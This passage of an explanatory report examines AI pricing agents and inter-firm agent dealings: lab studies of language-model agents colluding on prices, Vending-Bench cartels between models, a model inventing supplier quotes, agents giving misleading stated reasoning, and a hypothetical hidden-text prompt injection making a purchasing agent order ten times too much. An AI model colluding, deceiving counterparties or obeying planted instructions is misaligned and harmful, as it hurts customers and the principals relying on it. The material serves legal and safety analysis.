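| GPT-5.2 with the profitability prompt | 1.79 |
| Monopoly level | 1.92 |

When the researchers asked whether a lower price than the competitor's would usually sell more, agents with either prompt said yes in all 20 trials, so the difference between the prompts was not due to knowledge. Telling agents to prefer earlier profit amounts to lowering d, which should have made undercutting more attractive. Instead, prices barely changed, and the agents' notes mentioned price wars more often.

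To find out whether fear of price wars kept prices up, Fish and colleagues rewound their simulations and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. When they inserted a plan to undercut instead, the price fell by about as much.

The actual punishments were mild. With the profitability prompt, a 10-cent price cut by one firm was followed by a cut of about 1 cent by the other in the next period. By the same estimates, even a lasting 10-cent cut would lower the other firm's price by only about 2 cents. This suggests that prices stayed high in large part because the agents were reluctant to undercut each other, although the estimates mostly reflect small price changes and a large cut might have provoked a stronger response.

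Agents that buy can also hold back from competing. Fish and colleagues had two agents bid repeatedly for an item that both valued equally. Competition should have left them with no profit. Each agent kept an average of 11.5% of the item's value as profit when the prompt stressed that lower bids mean higher profits, and 0.6% when it stressed that higher bids win more often.

### Agents that can talk to their rivals

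*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes an experiment in which AI sellers colluded much more when they could message each other. Regulatory oversight reduced the collusion, and pressure from an authority figure increased it. A related experiment used a simulated chief executive who demanded higher margins.

The company Andon Labs has tested how models treat rivals when they can communicate freely. In its Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location for a simulated year, each trying to make as much money as possible. According to Claude World, an unofficial site, Claude Opus 4.6 recruited its three competitors, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro, into a price-fixing cartel in February 2026. They agreed to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water.

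Later models differed widely in how readily they colluded. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still took part in cartels, but less than earlier models did. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate collusion when it played against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games, while its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. A company that updates its agent's model could therefore change how the agent treats competitors without changing its instructions.

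Agents can win these games without colluding. GPT-6 Sol won three of its four games against Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, and none of the three models colluded. But there were few games, and the setup may encourage ruthless behavior. In at least one version, the prompt included a threat to shut down less profitable agents, according to *Andon Labs*, a page of unofficial notes on Anthropic's model documentation.

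### Doubts about real markets

Real markets often have more than two sellers, and the sellers differ. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tested how much these conditions affect prices, using language-model agents that were either patient or pursued only immediate profit. The table shows how far prices rose above the competitive level.

| Agents in the market | Price increase |
|---|---|
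| Two that want immediate profit | about 0% |
| One patient, one that wants immediate profit | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| Two patient, one running on a larger model | 21% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

The sharp fall from three sellers to five fits the theory that sellers must be more patient to sustain coordination as their number grows. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program prevented lasting coordination, because the Q-learning program couldn't interpret the prices the language model used to signal cooperation. Differences in model size did little to help customers.

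Collusion might also weaken when firms use different prompts. When Fish and colleagues gave one firm the profitability prompt and the other the undercutting prompt, the second firm charged less and earned more than its rival. A company in that market would therefore have a reason to choose the undercutting prompt. But both firms still charged more than the competitive price.

Agents in these experiments may also be pricing badly rather than colluding. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) repeated the two-firm experiment with a newer model, GPT-6-Luna. Three of five markets settled into collusion. In the other two, prices stayed above the monopoly level, so both firms would have earned more by charging less. New agents also tended to open near the maximum customer price stated in the prompt, so including that number may have raised prices. Customers pay too much either way, but a company has much more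 reason to fix an agent that overshoots the monopoly price than one that hits it.

Fish and colleagues accept that their market leaves out many complications. Their main reply is that the results hold under several changes, such as random shifts in demand, products of different quality and a switch to a model released two years later. They also note that sellers may be less diverse than critics assume. By early 2024, OpenAI's store for customized chatbots already offered pricing assistants, which competing sellers could use with identical instructions.

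Some evidence comes from real markets, but it concerns older software. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied German petrol stations that appeared to have adopted pricing algorithms from about 2017. Where two or three stations competed, margins increased only if all of them had adopted the algorithms. This is consistent with the algorithms weakening competition, though the economists had to infer from price patterns which stations used them.

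Companies are now starting to use language models for pricing too. Fish and colleagues report that several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI pricing tools. Adopting such a tool isn't evidence of collusion, and few studies have observed AI agents interacting in a live market. The laboratory results are good evidence that language-model agents can keep prices high in markets with two or three sellers, but weak evidence of how often they will.

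### What competition law covers

Competition law mostly targets how rivals arrive at a high price rather than the price itself. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act requires a contract, combination or conspiracy. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty covers agreements and also "concerted practices", in which rivals knowingly cooperate instead of competing but stop short of a full agreement. British law has a very similar rule. Under all three, a firm may watch its rivals' public prices and adapt its own.

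A cartel that agents formed by email would probably count as an agreement if a court treated the messages as the companies' own. Even a rejected invitation to collude could cause legal trouble in the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long treated such invitations as an unfair method of competition.

Two agents that keep prices high only by watching each other probably break no law. This gap in the law predates AI: the law professor Donald Turner argued in 1962 that courts could hardly order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions when setting prices, because no sensible firm could obey. A judge would have to say what the price should have been. The gap matters more if AI agents reach high prices more reliably than human managers do.

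The law has moved furthest on companies that share a vendor. In 2025, a US federal appeals court in California rejected hotel guests' claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software, because buying the same product from one vendor did not in itself restrain competition. The guests had not shown that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data.

Another appeals court, the Third Circuit, ruled the other way on 29 July 2026 in a case about casino hotels in Atlantic City, according to *AI演算法定價恐涉壟斷* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report. Guests accused the hotels of feeding nonpublic prices and occupancy rates into a program called Rainmaker and following its recommendations about 90% of the time. They said room prices rose even while occupancy was falling. The court found the accusation plausible, which lets the case continue but doesn't settle whether the hotels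 colluded. It cited an argument by Maureen Ohlhausen, a former FTC commissioner, that if a person isn't allowed to collect every competitor's confidential pricing strategy and tell each one what to charge, an algorithm probably isn't either.

The best-known case involves RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department sued it in 2024, alleging that the software used competing landlords' confidential data to push up rents. RealPage agreed to a proposed settlement in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. Under its terms, the software may not use competitors' nonpublic data when it recommends a rent, and any nonpublic data used to train RealPage's models must be at least 12 months old. The company also has to remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts, and accept a court-appointed monitor.

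State legislators have gone further. Since December 2025, New York has barred landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates prices using data from several owners. A California law in force since January 2026 covers all industries. It forbids using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy or coercing others into adopting the algorithm's recommended prices. It also makes such cases easier to bring, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action by the defendants.

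European and British authorities have relied more on existing law. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors say that pricing practices illegal offline will very probably be illegal online too, and that a firm is responsible for its pricing algorithm much as it is for an employee. The CMA's guidance from the same year is similar. Both warn against exchanging sensitive information through a shared tool, but neither makes it illegal for a firm's own software to adapt to public prices.

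The US Justice Department and the FTC are updating their guidelines for competitors that work together, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In May 2026, Daniel Glad, a senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Fish and colleagues, who quote the speech, point out that companies may find this standard hard to meet. A careful merchant could ask a chatbot whether it would collude and be told that it would not, as Fish and colleagues were when they asked GPT-4.

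### Testing the remedies

The easiest remedy is to tell agents not to collude, but this seems unreliable. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested it in a game in which two firms decide how much of two products to make. In earlier experiments with the game, language-model agents had divided the market, with each firm specializing in the product it could make more cheaply. An anti-collusion rule in every agent's prompt made no reliable difference. An external system that looked for signs of coordination and imposed penalties reduced severe collusion from half of the runs to about 6%. Such a system needs data from every firm in the market, so a regulator or a marketplace could run one, but a single company could not.

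Developers can also train models to refuse to form cartels. The contrast between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 suggests that a developer can get rid of open cartel-making within one model generation. But the change was narrow, since Opus 5.5 still invented competing quotes to get lower prices from suppliers. Such training may also have no effect on tacit collusion, because the model receives no proposal to refuse.

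Companies or regulators could read the agents' reasoning to look for collusion. *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey, describes a study in which the most collusive model openly stated its intention to cooperate but gave misleading reasons for its decisions. The model whose stated reasoning was most faithful to its decisions also kept prices above the competitive level. The survey concludes that reading the reasoning is not enough to detect collusion. A regulator would also have to compare prices with costs or test the agents in simulated markets.

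Replacing the agents disrupts collusion but doesn't necessarily lower prices. *Sticky Collusion* tested this in the three markets that had settled into collusion, replacing one or both agents with new ones that had no memory of past prices. Over the next ten periods, both prices stayed in the collusive range 100% of the time if the original agents remained, 30% if one was new and 3% if both were. But the new agents opened above the monopoly price, so customers paid more at first.

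Limits on data sharing, such as those in the RealPage settlement, can stop a vendor from pooling its clients' confidential data. They wouldn't have affected the agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment, because each agent used only public prices and its own firm's results.

Slowing price changes should in theory discourage coordination, because a firm that cuts its price has more time to profit before rivals respond. Since 2001, Western Australia has required petrol stations to announce each price a day ahead and keep it for 24 hours. Byrne and de Roos (2019) found that stations in Perth nevertheless learned to coordinate. The market leader, BP, used its prices to signal when others should raise theirs, and the published price data made these signals easy to follow. A day may be too short a delay, and publishing everyone's prices can undo the benefit.

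A large buyer can do more to protect itself than a consumer can. The retailer could invite five shelving makers to bid instead of two, and not tell them what the winning bid was. The agents in Fish and colleagues' auctions were told the winning bid after every round. The retailer could also combine its monthly orders into one yearly contract. If d is 0.9 from one month to the next, two makers can sustain a high price on monthly orders. Between yearly contracts, d is 0.9^12, or about 0.28, which is well below 1/2, so each maker would do better to undercut the other.

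## Who is bound and who pays when companies' agents deal

Suppose the retailer wants 40 bays of shelving at $2,200 each, or $88,000. Its agent downloads the maker's catalogue, which contains hidden white text on a white background. According to this text, the price applies only to orders of 400 bays, and the buyer has already approved that quantity. The agent orders 400 bays for $880,000. The maker's agent accepts within seconds, and the maker starts buying steel. The retailer's finance department notices a week later. The agent's mandate capped its spending at $100,000, but the purchasing software did not enforce the limit.

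This case is invented, but the attack is realistic. Every model in Liu's negotiation tests sometimes followed planted instructions. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues cite a study that found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organization, prepared their framework for the Australian government.

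### Identity and authority

Before the maker accepts an order, it needs to know whose agent sent it and what that agent is allowed to agree to. A company name in a message proves little, because anyone can type one. Several new protocols instead rely on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can make but anyone can check.

Agent2Agent, or A2A, is an open standard that lets agents built by different companies exchange messages and tasks. An agent publishes a "card" listing its name, skills, web address and login requirements, and its owner can sign the card. If the maker already knows which key belongs to the retailer, a signed card links the agent to the retailer, but it doesn't show that the retailer has authorized the agent to make purchases.

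The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) covers authority to buy. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds of signed mandate, a checkout mandate for what the agent is buying and a payment mandate for the payment. Each can be open or closed. According to AP2's overview, an open checkout mandate records the user's goals and limits before the agent has settled on a purchase. A closed mandate authorizes one specific action. If nobody will be present to approve the purchase, the user signs an open mandate that authorizes the agent's key, and the agent later uses that key to sign the closed mandate.

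The seller can sign as well. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for shopping through agents, can incorporate AP2. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* (2026) requires the checkout mandate to contain the seller's full signed terms. The buyer-side signature therefore also covers the seller's signature, and neither side can later change the quantity without detection.

AP2 doesn't establish who the agent is, according to *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*, a guide by the vendor Eco. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol does, by adding a signed identity to the agent's web requests.

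| Signed record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A2A agent card | Who published the agent's details | Whether the agent may buy anything |
| Visa's agent signature | Which agent sent the request | What its principal allowed |
| Open checkout mandate | The limits the principal set | Whether the agent chose well within them |
| Closed checkout mandate | The agent's approval of exact items and terms | Why the agent approved them |
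| Payment mandate | Approval to pay for that purchase | Whether the goods will arrive |

If the retailer had signed an open mandate with a cap of 50 bays, the maker's system could have rejected the order for 400. Without a cap, every signature on the order would be valid, because the agent misled by the hidden text holds the right key. Signed mandates can stop an agent from exceeding its limits but not from making a bad purchase within them.

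But the retailer wouldn't want the maker to see its price limit. Eco notes that the format of these mandates lets their holder reveal only what a particular checker needs. In principle, the retailer could show the maker its quantity cap and keep its price limit private.

A limit can also change during a negotiation. Reid and colleagues describe a company that authorizes its agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then realizes it meant $10,000 and corrects the figure. The agent checks its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. An agent should therefore check its authority again just before it commits.

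Payment systems for agents are already in use. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay, which lets merchants and banks see when an agent made a purchase, launched in Australia in January 2026. But these systems mainly serve shoppers. Companies often pay for large supply orders by bank transfer, which AP2's overview lists as a future addition. AP2 is also still changing. FARIGATE, a vendor whose software checks AP2 mandates, says AP2's backers have contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets sign-in standards.

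An agent may need permission from the site it uses as well as from its principal. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over an agent that shopped in customers' Amazon accounts. In March 2026, a federal judge in California found that Amazon would probably win, because it had not given the agent permission, even though the customers had. The judge temporarily barred the agent from those accounts, but an appeals court soon paused the order.

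### Whether there is a contract

In most of the United States, the order can bind the retailer even if nobody there knew about it. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute from the Uniform Law Commission, is law in the District of Columbia and every state except New York, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14 allows two firms' "electronic agents" to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms, in the wording of the Massachusetts version (Massachusetts General Court, *Section 14*). New York has its own law on electronic signatures, and a federal statute protects contracts formed by electronic agents if their actions are legally attributable to the parties.

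Section 14 removes only the objection that no human was involved. Colorado Revised Statutes' *Automated transaction* states that other contract law still determines the terms. A court would look for an offer and an acceptance, and in the shelving case it would probably find both, for 400 bays at $2,200 each.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a similar Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It has legal force only where a country enacts it. Under the Model Law, a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed it (UNCITRAL, 2025). The Model Law also covers attribution, which means legally treating an agent's act as that of a particular firm. The two firms can agree on a procedure for attribution, for example by accepting a marketplace's rules. Otherwise, the act is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out.

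The guide lists factors that help identify this person, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. In the shelving case, these point to the retailer rather than to its agent's provider. The retailer can't avoid attribution solely because the order was unexpected. Once the action is attributed to the retailer, other law determines what it owes.

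The retailer might object that its agent had no authority to spend more than $100,000. This argument would often fail if a human employee had signed the order. Under apparent authority, a firm generally has to honor a deal if its own conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that the employee could make it. An AI agent isn't an agent in this legal sense. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats computer programs as tools, and so does UNCITRAL. A court would therefore probably see the limit as a private setting on the retailer's own tool, a setting the maker had no way of knowing about.

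### Whether a mistake can undo the order

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) is probably the best-known judgment on mistakes in contracts between computer programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed about 98% of the market-making orders on it (standing offers that keep a market active). In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its quoting program, which lost access to outside prices, and orders on the exchange thinned out. Quoine's software calculated that two customers might no longer be able to repay their loans, and automatically bought the cryptocurrency ether for them at the best price available.

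That price came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its software used a preset price of 10 bitcoin per ether whenever it found too few orders to work from. The market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. The court ruled four to one that Quoine had broken its contract.

The majority found that the customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, but had not been mistaken about a term of the trades. The programs had arrived at a price exactly as their designers intended. Even a mistake about a term would have undone the trades only if B2C2 knew of it, or should have known of it and behaved unconscionably.

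Since no one at B2C2 had seen the trades in advance, the court looked at what the firm's programmer, who was also a director, knew from when he wrote the program until the trades. It asked whether he had set the price with actual or constructive knowledge that only someone making a mistake would ever accept it, and whether he was acting to take advantage of such a mistake. He had chosen the price mainly to keep the software running and protect the firm in unusual conditions, and he had not foreseen the chain of failures at Quoine.

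The retailer has a slightly better case than Quoine's customers, because it can argue that it was mistaken about a term, the quantity. But it would still have to show what the maker knew. The court also gave an example that resembles the shelving case. If B tells A a lie that leads A to accept C's offer, and C neither knew of the lie nor took part in it, A's contract with C stands. If an outsider altered the catalogue without the maker's knowledge, the maker would argue that it is in C's position. If the maker planted the text itself, the retailer could probably cancel for fraud without relying on the law of mistake.

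The test of the programmer's knowledge works for a program that follows rules someone wrote. B2C2's director picked the number 10 and could explain why. But nobody at the maker wrote a rule to accept an order for 400 bays from this customer. The maker's staff only told the agent to accept profitable orders, and the provider's engineers, who trained a general model, may never have heard of the maker. The model might respond differently to the same order the next time. If a court asked only what these people had in mind, it would usually find that they had never considered such an order. A firm could then keep the profits from an obvious mistake because it had left the decision to an agent.

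Learned models can also produce text that looks like knowledge of a mistake. Suppose the maker's agent writes in its reasoning that an order for 400 bays is ten times this customer's usual order and probably an error, then accepts it anyway. It is unclear whether this note counts as the maker's knowledge. The trial judge in *Quoine* applied the programmer test to deterministic programs like B2C2's and expected the law to develop for AI. UNCITRAL considered a rule for determining a party's state of mind when an automated system acts, but left the question to judges.

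The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, proposed a test that adapts more easily to language models. He asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. B2C2's director had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown", so he evidently recognized that something had gone wrong. But under this test, sellers could be less sure that a surprising order will stand. The majority answered that the parties had chosen to trade by program and hadn't negotiated a right to review the results.

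UNCITRAL's Model Law has an optional rule, Article 8, that is close to Mance's approach. Under it, the maker couldn't rely on the order if the retailer could not reasonably have expected its agent to place it, and the maker knew or should have known this. The guide makes clear that Article 8 covers interference by third parties. Both conditions could be hard for the retailer to meet. AI agents are known to be vulnerable to planted text, so a court might decide that the retailer should have expected such an order. On the second condition, the maker has more reason to be suspicious if the retailer has bought 40 bays every year than if it is a new customer.

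The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* offers less help. Section 10 lets a person undo their own error in dealing with the other side's electronic agent if the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. That rule doesn't apply in the shelving case because no person made the error. But the section also covers firms that have agreed on a procedure for catching errors. If the retailer followed the procedure and the maker skipped a required confirmation that would have revealed the problem, the retailer could avoid the order. Companies can therefore protect themselves by agreeing that large orders need a second confirmation.

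### Who bears the loss

Suppose the retailer still wants its 40 bays, so the dispute is about the other 360. Each costs $2,000 to make, so the maker expected a profit of 360 × $200 = $72,000. It has spent $300,000 on steel for them, which it can resell for $200,000. The table shows what the retailer would pay under four outcomes, ignoring legal costs.

| Outcome for the extra 360 bays | Retailer pays | Maker's gain or loss |
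|---|---|---|
| The contract stands and the retailer breaks it | $172,000 | $72,000 gain |
| A court undoes the order, with no compensation | $0 | $100,000 loss |
| The retailer covers the loss on the steel | $100,000 | $0 |
| The firms split the loss on the steel | $50,000 | $50,000 loss |

The first row follows the usual rule for damages, which aims to put the maker in the position it would have been in if the retailer had kept the contract. The retailer will want someone else to cover part of this amount.

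A company can't shift the blame to its AI agent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that customers could claim a bereavement discount after buying a ticket. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

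*Moffatt* is weak authority for a dispute between two companies. The tribunal's decisions don't bind courts, and the case concerned false information given to a consumer rather than a contract made by an agent. Air Canada was liable because it had been careless, so the case doesn't settle whether a company that had taken every reasonable precaution would be liable.

A broader California law, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they weren't at fault or that someone else shares the blame, so the law doesn't settle how a deployer and a provider should divide a loss.

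The retailer could try to recover money from the provider, but business contracts for AI services commonly cap the provider's liability at about a year's fees. If the retailer paid $5,000 for the service last year, it would get at most $5,000 toward its $172,000 bill, unless a court set the cap aside. It would also have to show that the provider broke a promise or was careless. Stocker and Lehr point out that users may not know which outside products and data their agent depends on, which may complicate a lawsuit. UNCITRAL's Model Law leaves claims against providers to other law.

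New product liability rules in the European Union won't help the retailer much. They treat software as a product and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. But they cover people's injuries, property damage and data loss, not a company's financial loss from a bad order. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI but withdrew it in 2025.

If the firms traded through a marketplace, its operator would take a legal risk by cancelling the order. The exchange in *Quoine* lost because its contract gave it no right to cancel, and it had told users that completed trades were irreversible. A warning on its website about "aberrant" prices did not change this. A marketplace that wants to correct obvious errors needs a clear rule that both firms have accepted beforehand.

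The maker could be responsible even if it didn't write the hidden text, for example if it failed to secure its website. But courts in many countries are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses caused by carelessness, and the retailer would have to prove what happened to the file.

Companies can settle much of this in their contracts. For example, they can set a maximum order size, allow a day to cancel and decide who pays if planted text misleads an agent. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) offer model terms for such contracts in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*. The European Law Institute, for which they are preparing the terms, had not yet approved the May 2026 draft.

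### Proving what happened

If the maker denies that its catalogue ever contained hidden text, the retailer will have trouble proving that it did. Both firms' logs show that the maker sent a file and the retailer sent an order for 400 bays. Either firm could have changed its log or its copy of the file, and neither can see the other's records. Reid and colleagues use the term "broken attribution chain" for cases in which firms can't join their records to reconstruct what happened.

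Three proposed controls build on each other. A shared identity system would link every agent to a firm that the agent's counterparts can verify. Each firm would sign records of its own agents' actions. These records would go into a shared log that nobody can alter without detection.

Suppose the maker signs a fingerprint of each catalogue it sends, which is a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does. If the code for the retailer's copy matches the signed one, the hidden text was already there when the maker signed, and if it doesn't, someone changed the file later. A match still wouldn't show whether the maker's staff or an intruder added the text. Signing a record commits the firm to its account, but Reid and colleagues caution that it doesn't prove the recorded action took place.

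AP2's signed mandates can also serve as evidence in a dispute, but mainly of what the parties authorized. To explain why the agent ordered 400 bays, the retailer would need the file the agent read and its instructions at the time. Reid and colleagues suggest labeling each piece of text with its origin and keeping the label through every later step, so that investigators could trace the number 400 back to the catalogue. They also suggest logging what an agent inferred from each message. A log of the text an agent received is stronger evidence than the agent's stated reasons, which may be misleading, as studies of collusion have found.

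Full logs can contain private information, such as the retailer's limit of $100,000. The firms could put only fingerprints in the shared log and open the underlying records if a dispute arises. Providers may also resist disclosure. UNCITRAL gives operation logs as an example of information that other laws might require firms to disclose, but notes that firms may be unable to get such information when it belongs to an outside provider.

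### What one firm can't do alone

Reid and colleagues' framework has three tiers, based on how much governance the agents share. Under singular governance, one organization controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organizations accept shared rules, for example in a marketplace or a standing supply agreement. In open environments, agents deal with strangers and no central authority sets the rules. The shelving deal would be federated if the two firms had a framework agreement, and open if the agent had found the catalogue online.

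The table shows some of the risks they describe for agents from different firms, with examples of controls.

| Risk | What one firm can do | What needs shared rules or systems |
|---|---|---|
| Agents read a term such as "deadline" differently | Require structured messages | Agree on definitions and test the agents together |
| Malicious instructions spread between agents | Filter or rephrase incoming text, limit permissions | Monitor shared channels, trace where text came from |
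| An agent bargains deceptively | Have a person approve major commitments | Set conduct rules, resolve disputes, track reputations |
| An agent makes an unauthorized deal | Have a person review large purchases | Have both agents confirm terms, then wait before completing |
| Many agents react to the same signal at once | Very little | Delay transactions, pause trading when activity becomes unstable |

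Several controls in the middle column would have helped the retailer. Filtering might have removed the hidden text, and a human reviewer would probably have questioned an order for $880,000. But agents can act faster than people can check them, so the retailer could reserve human review for orders that are unusually large or can't be reversed.

The framework is a guide to possible failures and does not measure how often they occur or how well the controls work. Reid and colleagues based it on existing research and conversations with people in industry. Through those conversations, they had found few organizations by mid-2026 that deliberately connected several agents, even internally. They wrote the framework to inform policymakers, but it makes no policy recommendations.

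Some tasks require more than one firm. The retailer can give its agent a signed identity, but this only helps if the maker trusts whoever issued it. Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues certificates for secure connections, largely solved a similar problem for websites, but no widely trusted equivalent exists for AI agents. Without one, a single party can also pose as many different parties. Researchers could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook.

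Canceling an identity is difficult too. If the retailer discovers that someone has stolen its agent's key, it needs to warn every firm that might accept the key. Without a central provider, it has no reliable way to do this. Credentials that expire quickly reduce the danger, but are inconvenient for agents that run for months.

A firm also can't test its agent against every counterpart, because it doesn't have their agents. It can build imitations, but these will reflect its own guesses. Stopping an error that is spreading across several marketplaces would require their operators to act together, and Reid and colleagues found no established arrangement for this. They also note that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it halted other companies' business.

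### Strict attribution or shared liability

Under strict attribution, the retailer is responsible for whatever its agent orders, regardless of why the agent ordered it. This is practical because the retailer chose the agent, wrote its mandate and could have capped orders at 50 bays for almost nothing. The maker can also start work without investigating every order, and needs little evidence beyond the signed order to enforce the contract.

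However, strict attribution gives the maker little reason to keep hidden text out of its catalogue. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that such text will cause a loss of $100,000. A scan that prevented this would be worth $1,000 a year. If the retailer always bears the loss, the maker won't pay even $300 for the scan. A dishonest maker might even profit from documents that confuse its customers' agents, as long as nobody could prove the confusion was deliberate.

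If the firms split every loss equally, the scan would save the maker $500 a year, so the maker would pay the $300 for it. But equal sharing can also discourage useful precautions. If the only effective protection were a filter that cost the retailer $700 a year, it would save the two firms more than that combined, but the retailer wouldn't buy it because its own share of the savings would be only $500.

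A rule based on fault avoids this problem by making a firm pay when it failed to take a precaution that was worth its cost. But a court would need to know what each firm did and what each precaution would have cost. That evidence is hard to get when the firms keep separate logs, and a legal dispute over it could easily cost more than the steel.

For deals between companies, the most workable rule is probably to hold the deploying firm to its agent's orders unless the counterpart caused the error or should have noticed it. UNCITRAL's rules on attribution and unexpected actions come close to this when a country adopts both. Courts could then settle most disputes from the signed order, and would need the counterpart's records only when the deploying firm had some reason to suspect the counterpart.

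This rule is harder to defend for a small company whose agent came with its sales software. The company may be unable to change the agent's settings, inspect its logs or negotiate the provider's liability cap. It can still owe its counterpart the full amount, but the case for letting it recover a share from the provider is stronger, because the provider can fix the same weakness for thousands of customers at once.

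## Trade and treaty bargaining between governments' agents

Two governments disputing a border can't look for other partners, as the retailer and the shelving maker can, and if their talks fail, they may use sanctions or force. Because fighting harms both, there is nearly always a settlement they would both prefer. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) examines what stops governments from finding it.

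### The bargaining range between two governments

Suppose governments A and B both claim a territory worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6, and each side loses 0.1 from the war whoever wins. Fighting is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than war.

In general, if p is A's chance of winning a war and c_A and c_B are each side's cost of fighting, the bargaining range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so a range exists whenever war costs anything. This assumes that the territory can be divided and that neither government enjoys gambling on war. A tariff dispute fits the model less closely, because it doesn't end with one side taking everything.

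Now suppose B believes that A's chance of winning is only 0.3. B expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from fighting, so it will concede at most 0.4. A still wants at least 0.5, so they can't reach a deal.

Fearon identifies two main reasons for such failures. Governments have private information and incentives to misstate it, and they may be unable to make credible commitments. Fearon considers a third possible reason, that some stakes can't be divided, logically sound but less convincing.

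### Secrets and reasons to bluff

Two fully rational governments with the same information should agree on the odds of a war. If they disagree, at least one of them knows something the other doesn't, or has made a mistake. They could avoid a war by sharing what they know, but they often have good reasons not to.

Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win a war. Japan's chief of staff gave Japan about an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its own army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan could have ruined its war plan by explaining it.

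Governments also bluff about how much they are willing to sacrifice. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military action against Serbia. The warning had little effect, as Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". If a government could get better terms just by claiming it would fight, it would make the claim whether or not it was true, so its rival learns nothing from it. A step that a bluffing government would be reluctant to take, such as mobilizing troops, is more convincing, but it can make war more likely.

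War can break out even when both sides agree on the odds of winning. Suppose A can make one final demand and doesn't know whether war would cost B 0.1 or 0.3, but thinks the higher cost has a 60% chance. B will accept a demand of up to 0.7 if its cost is low and up to 0.9 if its cost is high. Demanding 0.7 gets A 0.7 without a war. If A's expected payoff from war is 0.5, demanding 0.9 gets it an average of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, with a 40% chance of war. An AI agent that faithfully maximized A's expected gain would demand 0.9.

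AI could help when governments disagree because of different mistakes by their analysts. Two governments that rely on similar models may reach similar estimates, and they could still make a deal even if both estimates were wrong in the same way. If both wrongly put A's chance of winning a war at 0.3, they would settle between 0.2 and 0.4. A would get less than it could have, but the two would avoid war.

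Governments that negotiate through AI agents still have reasons to bluff, and they can tell an agent to exaggerate just as they can tell an ambassador. The two sides could give their secrets to a neutral AI mediator that reveals only whether a deal is possible, but unless the mediator could check what they said, each would gain by misstating its limit, as firms do. Agents that leak their principals' limits, as the models in Liu's tests did, would leave governments with less private information. A government that knew about the leaks would probably stop telling its agent the limit. AI may also create new secrets, because a rival can't photograph a program's abilities from space as it can warships.

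*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin landed heads. If so, even a good AI adviser might recognize that a dispute is dangerous but be unable to predict whether it will end in war.

### Promises that a stronger government can break

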